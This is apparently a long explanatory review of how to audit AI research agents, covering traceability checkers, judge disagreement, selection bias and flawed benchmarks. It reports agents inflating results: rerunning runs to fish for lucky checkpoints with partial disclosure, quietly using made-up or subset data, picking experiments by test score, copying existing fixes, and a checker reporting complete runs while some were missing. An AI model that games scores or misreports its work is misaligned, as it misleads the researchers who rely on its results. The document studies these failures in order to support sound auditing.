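The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker had found the right entry, but the score fell just short, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and the words about the other numbers reduced its overlap with the entry. In six, the decoys fitted equally well. In the other 18, a different entry scored best, often a log line or an entry with a generic label. These misses don't indicate whether the reported numbers are correct.

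An auditing program can also contain mistakes. Zhu and colleagues reviewed a sample of Claude's apparent errors on the financial questions and found 18 kinds of fault in their scoring software. After they fixed these, the share of Claude's claims that referred to the right thing rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers had not changed. An auditor should therefore check some of the failures by hand before accusing an agent of misreporting.

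The same caution applies to comparisons between agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 submissions containing 14,577 claims. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the numbers were, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable claims regardless of which agent wrote the paper.

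That can't be the whole explanation. Even if every number in a paper were traceable, a checker that finds only half of the traceable numbers would certify only 50% of them, not 76%. It must have found a larger share of the traceable numbers in the papers by the two OpenAI models, perhaps because their result files had clearer labels. Clear labels help readers, but an agent with poor labels may have reported its results just as accurately.

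Claude Opus 5.5 is the hardest case to interpret. The benchmark's judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied only two or three traceability criteria to each submission, so it examined only a few headline numbers. When the researchers read 14 of the uncertified claims, they found that some were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with numbers, while the agent had computed others during writing without saving them anywhere. The researchers suspect that the headline numbers were sound and many of the others were not, but they would need more labelled claims to confirm this.

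### How much the verdict depends on the judge

The 21 passes also depend on the judge. Lee and colleagues compared their judge with the scientists who had set the problems, but they asked the scientists about scientific merit, not whether the numbers could be traced to the logs. The judge was also the same model as the best-performing agent.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions using the official instructions and criteria. Opus passed 12, while the official judge had passed six. Opus passed seven that the official judge had failed and failed one that the official judge had passed.

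The strict pass rule makes such differences likely, since changing the answer to one criterion can change the verdict on the whole paper. Some of the disagreement may be chance, because the second judge graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once. When Lee and colleagues ran both judges four times on 52 submissions, Claude reached the same integrity verdict every time for only 69% of them, and GPT-6 Astra for 87%. But in the 30-paper comparison, Claude also failed 5.4 percentage points fewer criteria per submission, a difference unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.014).

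Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's models, then Anthropic's, then the models with downloadable weights. So bias towards its own company's models probably doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra ranked OpenAI's first. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's models, but its leniency did not differ between companies by a statistically significant amount. The ranking is more trustworthy than the pass rate of 21 of 135, which is one judge's count under a very strict rule. A different judge might well have passed twice as many.

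### What makes a number traceable

A reader can trace a number quickly if the software saved the right details when the run took place. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a proposed system for writing papers with AI, would link every reported number to the code version, a hash of the data, the seed, the computing environment, the logs and the outputs. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. For run 12 of the leaf classifier, the most useful details would be these:

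| Detail | Record for run 12 | Mistake it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | run_12 | Taking the number from another run |
| Code version | The version of the training script | Reporting a score from an older script |
| Data | The hash of the second grower's photographs | Using the laboratory's own photographs |
| Seed | 2 | Reporting one seed as an average |
| Metric | Accuracy, single run | Reporting a standard deviation as a mean |

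The list of runs must also be complete. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the script that launched the runs. It then wrote a program that checked for missing results against the launch script instead of the plan, so the program reported "41/41" runs complete and missed the four omitted experiments.

*PROV-DM* (2013), a specification from the web standards body W3C, provides a standard way to record the links between runs and files. It defines provenance as a record of the people, things and activities involved in producing something, and it has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a training run. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility.

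Relations connect them. Run 12 *used* the second grower's photographs, and a result file *was generated by* run 12. The average *was derived from* the result files of runs 11 to 15. A reader can follow these links from the number in the paper back to the photographs. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to work that AI agents do.

The links alone don't prove that a result came from a particular input. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, a script could load the second grower's photographs and then compute its score on the laboratory's own.

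A more basic problem is that a source can influence a statement without supporting it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, centres on this distinction. The leaf agent may really have copied 0.842 from run 12, in which case the link from the report to the file would be correct but the claim would still be wrong. PROV's core relations cover use, production and responsibility, but none of them means "supports".

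Yin and colleagues propose to add this missing relation by giving each claim its own record, which would point to the exact row and value the claim relies on. A separate record would state whether a check found the claim supported. If later evidence contradicted a claim, the claim would remain in the log with the contradiction attached, so nobody could change the history unnoticed. A reviewer could then look up every unsupported claim in the final paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that Yin and colleagues have not built the checker in this design. *Paper Pilot* has not implemented its record format either.

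A laboratory can get much of the benefit more simply by requiring the agent to name an entry in a results file and having software insert the value, instead of letting the agent type numbers into the report. If the agent named the average for the second grower, the software would insert 0.795. The agent could still name the wrong entry, but the reader would see which one it had chosen. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that this would prevent most of the misattributions they found.

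Most published systems don't give outsiders enough to do any of this. Code is usually available, but only 38% of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with seeds or execution traces, and the share that came with both may be lower. The survey didn't test whether the code ran. Even in *Into the Unknown*, where the instructions listed the files that agents had to submit, 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, such as missing training logs for each seed.

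## Counting the attempts behind the reported result

Missing training logs are a problem even when every reported number is real, because a reader can't judge a score without knowing how many others the agent could have reported instead. Suppose the leaf agent tries 20 texture filters, none of which has any effect. Each version scores slightly above or below the old classifier's 84.0% by chance, and the best one gets 84.9%. The agent reports that this filter raises accuracy by 0.9 points. The report would pass every check so far, because the log contains the run, the code applies the filter, and 84.9% traces to the right file. A reader would need to see the other 19 scores to suspect that the gain is luck.

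The highest score among several runs is usually due partly to luck, so it overstates how good the method is. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. A reader who knows the number of attempts and the size of the noise can estimate how large the overstatement is.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose the 20 classifiers are equally good and their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around 84.0%. The standard deviation is 0.5 points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between 83.5% and 84.5%. The best of the 20 is below some level x only if all 20 are. If the runs are independent, the probability of this is:

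P(best of N is below x) = F(x)^N

Here F(x) is the probability that a single run scores below x. The best of 20 runs has an even chance of scoring below x when F(x) is 0.966, because 0.966 raised to the 20th power is about 0.5. On a bell curve, that x is 1.82 standard deviations, or 0.91 points, above the mean. The average best score is slightly higher, at 1.87 standard deviations or 0.93 points, because the best score is occasionally very high. An agent that tries 20 useless filters should therefore expect the best one to score about 84.9%.

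| Equal, independent runs | Expected lead of the best over the mean, in standard deviations | Lead with noise of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

The lead grows quickly at first and then slowly. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets, found the same pattern in real classifiers. It measured performance by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Reporting the best of 10 random seeds raised the AUC by an average of 0.016, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The second increase is 1.63 times the first, matching the ratio of 2.51 to 1.54 in the table. The effect shrinks as datasets grow, because scores on more examples are less noisy.

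Selection is therefore much more likely to explain a small gain than a large one. The leaf agent's original gain, from 84.0% to 88.1%, is more than eight standard deviations if the noise is 0.5 points. No feasible number of reruns would produce a gain that large by luck, but the grey cardboard could still explain it.

The same problem affects statistical tests. A test at the 5% level wrongly finds an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. In 20 independent tests with no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for AI models, includes a task in which a supervisor tells a researcher to report one significant experiment and suppress the other 11. The reported experiment has a p-value of 0.031, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur 3.1% of the time without any real effect. But in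 12 independent experiments with no real effect, at least one p-value would be this low about 31% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.42% here, so the result is no longer significant.

### When runs share their luck

These calculations assume that the runs' scores are independent. If the scores are correlated, they differ less from run to run, and the agent gains less by selecting the best one. When every pair of runs has the same correlation ρ, the expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 runs has an expected lead of 0.47 points instead of 0.93. For 20 one-sided tests for improvement, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance of at least one false success from 64% to about 34%. The Bonferroni correction is then stricter than necessary.

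Two runs can have nearly identical designs and still have independent random errors. If the agent trains the same classifier 20 times with different seeds, the seeds' effects are independent and the full 0.93 points apply. If it trains one classifier and scores 20 slightly different versions of it, most of the random error is common to all of them. A test set that happens to contain easy photographs also raises every score. This doesn't change which run scores highest, but it inflates all the results, and comparing the runs can't reveal it.

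In practice, attempts usually differ in quality as well as luck, so part of the best attempt's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the part due to luck. If real differences in quality account for a share h² of the variance in measured scores, the best candidate's score overstates its quality by a fraction 1 − h² of its lead, on average. If h² is one half and an agent's best filter leads by 0.93 points, the expected real lead is about 0.47 points.

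An agent that keeps any change that seems to help can accumulate harmful ones. In an example from the same paper, a change lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise, which is half a point with the leaf numbers. In about 16% of trials, the change will appear to help, by an average of 0.26 points. An agent that tests many such changes once each and keeps the apparent successes will report steady progress while its classifier gets worse.

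### What to count as an attempt

The number of training runs usually understates how many results an agent could choose from, because it can evaluate each trained model several times. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 attempts by agents to improve language models with further training, which averaged 3.82 training runs and 13.80 evaluations each. If noise gives scores a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of four independent scores will exceed the mean by 0.51 points on average, and the best of 14 by 0.85. The evaluations were probably correlated, which would lower the figure for 14, but a reader who counted only training runs could still underestimate the inflation.

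Runs that the agent stopped early also count as attempts if it saw a disappointing score before stopping them. A run that crashed before producing any score does not inflate the reported result, though it belongs in the log for other reasons.

Each program written to implement an idea also counts as an attempt. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fixed the description of each idea, had agents write independent programs for it, and compared the best-scoring program with fresh implementations. Across 31 classification tasks, the selected program was ahead by 0.38 accuracy points (uncertainty range 0.08 to 0.82) in one setting and by 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) in another that gave the agent more freedom. In an analysis of the freer setting that took into account whether programs followed the description, removing a single task cut the advantage from 0.33 to 0.01. The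 size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but it is still useful to distinguish an idea from its implementation, because a high score may be due to one program and not to the idea that the paper credits.

Some choices leave no failed attempt to count. The leaf agent might look at the photographs, notice that a filter seems to work well on large leaves, and run a single test on large leaves only. If small leaves had looked more promising, the agent would have tested those instead. The log contains one test, but the chance of a false success is higher than 5% because the data influenced which test the agent ran. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths, and *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) applies the phrase to AI agents.

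### Four suspected faults in two research systems

An automated research system can select lucky results without any decision by a model, because its software includes a step that picks the best experiment. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) checks for this fault in The AI Scientist-v2 and in Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that takes a research idea through to a written report. The paper also checks both systems for choosing easy benchmarks, using test data in training, and reporting only the more flattering measure of success.

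The researchers invented a task so that the underlying models could not have memorised the answers. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learned to predict the labels. Because the researchers wrote the rules and labels, they could control the difficulty and noise.

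To test how AI agents choose benchmarks, researchers asked Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 to pick four of 20 datasets. The datasets had random names, and each was listed with a supposed best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, which the researchers had shuffled. The AI Scientist-v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the researchers removed the scores. Both systems chose before running any experiments, so neither could have picked the datasets on which its own method had worked best.

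Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the labels to test whether the systems peeked at test data. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with the false labels, so its accuracy should not go much above 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would suggest that the program had seen the test labels. The researchers ran each system 20 times and found no peeking. Kasirzadeh says in the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* that the systems did peek, but the published results contradict this.

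Some scores did exceed the limit because the agents had changed the data. Agent Laboratory once used only part of the dataset and reported 71.0% when the limit was 70%. In another run it generated its own data. Its papers disclosed neither choice. The AI Scientist-v2 used a subset or made up new data in five runs, and in three of them it reported 100% accuracy. Its papers sometimes didn't disclose this either. These runs have the same kind of problem as the substituted datasets that FabScore found.

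To test whether the systems would report only the higher of two scores, Luo and colleagues invented two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. They then added noise that lowered one measure more than the other. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 runs and only the shape measure in three, all of them runs in which the shape measure was higher. Overall, what it reported depended much more on the order of the list than on the scores. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 others it reported neither and used measures of its own choosing. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse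 in either system.

They did find that the systems selected experiments by test score. From each of 20 projects per system, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. This change should not affect which experiment a system chooses, because test data are meant for judging a method after the choice. In 200 trials under each condition, it strongly affected both systems' choices.

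| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems gave the test scores to the model that made the choice, so a better-behaved model would only partly solve the problem. The experiment doesn't measure how much the selection inflated any published score, since validation and test results seldom conflict as sharply as they did here. It also covers only two systems, running on models that are now well behind the best. But it shows that a paper's claim that the test set wasn't used in training can be true even when the system used test scores to choose which experiment to report.

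### What an auditor can see in the paper

A finished paper rarely reports the rejected experiments, so selection should be hard to detect without the log. Luo and colleagues tested this with an auditor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Faults such as data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real projects, so they inserted these by hand and changed the code and logs to match.

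With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. It also caught 67% of the projects that had selection by test score, up from 32%, while false alarms for this problem hardly changed, from 25% to 27%.

This strongly supports asking for the logs, but it is weaker evidence that the auditor is reliable. Across all four faults, the auditor caught 78.3% of the affected projects and wrongly flagged 30.0% of the others. If one project in ten had a fault, it would raise about 78 correct alarms and 270 false ones per 1,000 projects. Faults inserted by hand may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

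An expert can sometimes suspect selection from the paper alone. R&D World describes an evaluation in which two agents worked on questions from unpublished conference submissions. The researchers who wrote those submissions reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. One reviewer, David Africa, wrote that "the results seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the data. A list of attempts could have confirmed or dispelled that suspicion.

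### Rerunning until the score improves

More recent agents have repeated an experiment to benefit from random variation in the results. The research organisation Epoch AI observed this in InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can discover a machine learning technique on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They had to beat a strong existing method by inventing a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique developed by human researchers in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

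When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up disclosed the reruns briefly, for some metrics but not others, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye do not settle how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

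Epoch's corrections removed most of the gains. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements from outside the task's scope, such as those from reruns. The drop therefore doesn't measure selection bias alone.

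The write-ups also described the agents' techniques in detail, although those techniques did little. They barely acknowledged the existing work behind the techniques. Owen and Bye did not consider the write-ups directly untrue. This is more troubling for a reader who checks only whether statements match the records, because the scores came from real runs. The case covers only one task with few submissions, so it can't show how often agents do this in ordinary research.

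Epoch also tried two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the evaluation by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't mention. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but dropped it after several negative experiments, and the change it presented as its main innovation contributed little.

### How to search without inflating the result

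Trying 20 filters is fine. Most useful methods come from some kind of search, and being able to try many options easily is a good reason to use an agent. The report becomes misleading when it presents the best-scoring filter as the only one tried, or gives the score used to select that filter as an estimate of how well it will perform. The agent can do this unintentionally, because it may have lost the earlier attempts in compaction.

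A complete list of runs lets a reader correct the reported result for the number of attempts. The software around the agent should produce this list, for the same reasons it should produce the execution log. Storage is cheap, and most of the effort goes into separating real attempts from crashes and duplicates. With the list, a reader can see that the best of 20 filters scored 84.9%, the average was 84.0%, and luck would account for the difference.

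To deal with forking paths, the laboratory has to fix the analysis before the first run. It writes down the main measure of success, the number of runs, the stopping condition, and the rule for choosing a winner, and saves the plan where the agent can't change it. Writing the plan takes perhaps an hour. The bigger drawback is the loss of flexibility, since a sensible researcher will sometimes learn halfway through that the plan was poor.

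A good rule can let agents depart from their plan if they disclose the changes. In *Into the Unknown*, a research problem on laser physics required agents to plan a grid of settings before running simulations. The original instructions warned agents against extending or shrinking the grid after seeing results. Lee and colleagues revised the instructions to let agents add a finer grid to locate a boundary more precisely, but not remove settings to hide unfavourable results. Agents must disclose every later addition or deletion and report all their random seeds. The laboratory can treat anything an agent finds outside the plan as a new hypothesis and test it on new data.

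The step that chooses among candidates should use validation data and have no access to the test scores. This would have removed the bias that Luo and colleagues found, and it may take only a few lines of code. But the laboratory has to set aside photographs that it could otherwise use for training. The chosen candidate's validation score is still inflated, so the report shouldn't use it as the final result.

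To find out how much of the winning classifier's score came from luck in training, the laboratory retrains it with seeds that played no part in the search and reports the average score. It needs to do the same for the old classifier. At 40 minutes a run, ten new runs of each would take about 13 hours. With noise of 0.5 points per run, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages would be about 0.22 points, so a true gain of 0.9 points would be easy to see.

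In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), rerunning the top candidates on fresh seeds reversed the ranking of two methods of searching for intrinsic rewards, the internal bonuses that guide a learning program. One method, CMA-ES, uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, and the other tries candidates at random. In the search, which used three seeds per task, the best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random one 0.610. The three finalists from each method then ran on ten fresh seeds per task. The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell and those of all three random-search finalists rose, which put random search ahead, 0.632 to 0.596.

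The winner's curse could explain why some scores fell, but it doesn't predict that others would rise. The paper suggests that the new seeds may have differed from the old ones, so both methods need to run on the same fresh seeds. The finalist with the best new score won, so even 0.632 is the best of three scores and may be slightly too high.

A fair comparison also gives the old method as many attempts as the new one. If the leaf agent had trained the old classifier 20 times, the best score would also have been about 84.9%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) makes this comparison for programs that repeatedly revise the software around an agent to improve its benchmark score. With similar amounts of computation, these programs did no better than simple methods that use the extra computation on the tasks themselves, and their improvements carried over poorly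 to new tasks. A fair comparison can double the computing bill, which may be why researchers often skip it.

The last step is a single test on data that played no part in the search. Its score is free of selection bias however many filters the agent tried, but it can still be noisy. An accuracy near 84% on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and reducing that to half a point takes about 5,400 photographs. Scoring both classifiers on the same photographs makes the comparison between them less noisy, because some of the error cancels.

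For cases where data are scarce, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes freezing a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splitting a pool of examples in two. In each split, one part sets each candidate's weight and the other measures the result. The report gives the average result, which estimates how well the selection procedure works on new examples, rather than the score of a single candidate that may have won by luck. The pool must not include data used to produce the shortlist.

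A held-out test also loses its value with use. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that the test becomes part of the search if researchers consult it repeatedly and revise the method in response. If the leaf laboratory gets a disappointing final score and sends the agent back to try another filter, it will need new photographs for the next final test.

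## Testing whether the result supports the conclusion

Suppose the leaf laboratory takes every precaution against selection bias, but the grower with the grey cardboard also supplied many of the photographs for the final test. The classifier again scores about 88%, but the report's conclusion that the filter recognises disease from the surface of a leaf is still false.

An accurate report can still draw a conclusion that its results don't support, either because a score measures something other than what its name suggests or because the explanation given for a sound result is wrong.

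### Scores that measure something else

In February 2025, Sakana AI, the Japanese company that developed The AI Scientist, announced an agent system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the system on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 operations written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Each kernel had to give the same output as PyTorch in less time. The system matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 operations, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those, and the paper reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few.

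Some of these speed-ups came from a flaw in the evaluation. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes one such bug in KernelBench. The evaluation software ran PyTorch first and the new kernel second, and the kernel could receive memory that still held PyTorch's answer. A kernel that computed only part of the answer left the remaining correct numbers in place and passed the test, and it finished sooner because it did less work. Running the new kernel first fixes the bug.

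Within days, Sakana apologised and acknowledged that a memory flaw in its evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). A worklog could have stated that such a kernel passed the check and ran 50 times faster, and both statements would have matched the execution log.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) later retested the kernels that Sakana had released for single operations, and also rebuilt the system with the flaw fixed.

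| | Sakana's report | Sakana's kernels, retested | Rebuilt system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up | 1.13 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Operations faster than PyTorch | 63 | 22 | 49 |

The reported figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, because Sakana had not published its evaluation script. But the gap between the last two columns suggests that the flaw both inflated the scores and steered the search towards bad kernels, since the system kept whichever kernels scored best. With a sound test, the same approach found useful kernels for more than twice as many operations.

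Some KernelBench tasks were also poor tests because a kernel could pass them while ignoring its input. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of an operation that subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with 0. If every test input lies between 0 and 1, the right answer is always 0. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer version of Sakana's system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks, but 1.49 times when the flawed tasks were excluded.

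A reader can catch the most extreme errors of this kind by checking whether a result is physically possible. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's makers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, gives an example. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so it needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel seems to finish sooner, either it skipped some of the work or the timer is wrong.

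In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported a different measurement error, which it found by searching the logs of its own evaluations. In one of its benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, agents must repair faults in real software that programmers have already fixed. CAISI had given the agents internet access so that they could install the programs they needed, but the repaired software was online too. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 read a later version of the code and then passed. The benchmark is supposed to measure the ability to devise a repair, but those two passes measure the ability to find an existing one.

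Two tasks change o3's score by only 0.4 percentage points. CAISI confirmed each case by hand but warns that its search may have missed others. The error matters much more to someone judging a discovery, because a discovery is usually a single result. If an agent with internet access solves one hard problem, a reader should check whether it opened a page containing the solution.

### What a log adds to a score

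In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue from cases like these that a benchmark reduces thousands of actions to a pass or a fail, so an agent that understood a fault gets the same mark as one that copied the repair. People then use the mark to predict how the agent will do in other work, but that prediction depends on how the agent passed, which the log records.

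Faulty tests can also make agents look worse than they are. Kirgis and colleagues examined the τ-Bench Airline benchmark, in which agents handle customers' requests to an airline. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. When the researchers excluded the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A model got credit for a task only if it passed in all five attempts.

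Those two figures imply an average score of about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, as one would expect if the answer keys were wrong. But the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. That made them more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them, so 40.0% may be too high.

The kernels are a partial counterexample to the word "necessary" in the paper's title, because *EvoEngineer* reran them without Sakana's logs and found that many were slow. A log containing only the word "correct" and a time would have helped little. Logs are most useful when the problem is how the agent got its answer, as with o3's two repairs. If the test itself is flawed, the reader needs the evaluation code or an independent test.

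### Right-looking results with the wrong explanation

In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a problem with a known solution. The agents had a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. A fast charged particle gives off light as it crosses the ice, and the detector records when each photon arrives. The task was to find out whether the arrival times can distinguish a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, from an electron.

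Photon arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons at moderate distances. A muon travels in a straight line, and the stretch of its track that sends light directly at the detector produces a sharp burst at the start. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light is spread over about 10 nanoseconds. The share of photons arriving within a nanosecond of the first is therefore higher for muons.

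Claude Opus 4.6 made 20 attempts under four sets of instructions. None of the five agents that worked without hints found this measure, while all five that received the formula reproduced it correctly. Three of the agents without hints came close. They also counted early photons, but defined "early" as the first 20–25% of the time between an event's first and last photon. The averages show how much this choice mattered:

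| Measure | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the first 20–25% of the event, at 10 metres | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Share in the first 20–25% of the event, at 25 metres | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Share in the first nanosecond, at 10 metres | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The agents concluded from the large difference at 10 metres that electrons produce a sharper burst at the start. The last row shows the opposite. Electron events at this distance contain about eight times as many photons, so they are more likely to include a few very late ones. These late photons lengthen the event and therefore the "early" window, which then includes nearly all the light. The measure therefore mostly reflected the number of photons. At 25 metres, where both particles produce about four photons per event, the difference disappears.

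In another set of attempts, the instructions falsely stated that electrons have the higher share of early photons. All five agents compared this statement with their data and rejected it. One of them then chose a different measure, the overall spread of arrival times, and defended it by claiming that the muon's path alone spreads the light over 10–15 nanoseconds. It did not check this claim against its data, although its own table listed a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than for electrons.

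Eulig counted four results that looked right but had wrong explanations among the 20 Claude attempts, and three among eight attempts by two Gemini 2.5 models. The conference's abstract of *Position* gives four of eight for Gemini. The abstract probably also counts a Gemini attempt that the full paper classes separately because its result was wrong too. In that attempt, the agent claimed an almost perfect separation at 10 metres, but its own data showed one little better than chance.

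These counts show that the problem occurs, but they can't establish how common it is, because Eulig labelled every attempt alone and all the attempts used one simulation. The three agents with the flawed window had also put other measures first in their reports, so a stricter judge might not have counted their main results as wrong, but the explanations were still false. This problem is different from a reasoning trace that hides the real reason for a choice, since an agent can describe its reasoning faithfully and be mistaken about the physics.

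### How often agents pass over evidence

The agents' own tables already contained some of the numbers that contradicted these explanations. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) did a larger study of how agents treat evidence, with more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. Some tasks followed a set procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the unknown ions in a solution.

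The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a balanced sample of reasoning traces as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a change of belief and so on. In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered evidence and went on without using it. It left a claim untested in 53% and never changed a belief in 71%. It revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26%, and applied several independent tests to one hypothesis in only 7%.

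People who labelled 25 of the traces agreed with the model 95.7% of the time, so the labels are probably a fair description of the text. Their implications for the results are less clear. Agents passed over evidence most often in the procedural tasks (82%), where they did best, and less often in the tasks that required hypotheses (60%), where they did worst. Much of the unused evidence may have been routine output that needed no response. An agent whose first hypothesis is right also has no reason to change it. A model can also use evidence without mentioning it in its trace.

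The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are now well behind the best, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But the labels suggest a useful way to read a log. A reader can find the result that fits the agent's explanation worst and check whether the agent then ran another test, narrowed the claim, or ignored the result.

### Sound engineering, poor judgment

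An agent can treat each result honestly and still draw a conclusion that its experiments are too weak to support. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran the evaluation in which the reviewer David Africa suspected that an agent had made its choices after seeing the data. In this design, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and researchers who wrote that paper review its output.

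They gave Claude Opus 4.8 two such questions, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. The researchers read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents reported false results five times, and the main agent caught all five errors before the final draft.

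The reviewers nevertheless scored the papers only 2 and 1 out of 6. One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agent tried six signals from inside the model, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and argued that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The results show only that these six signals failed on the data tested, most of which the agent had altered to make it differ from the training data.

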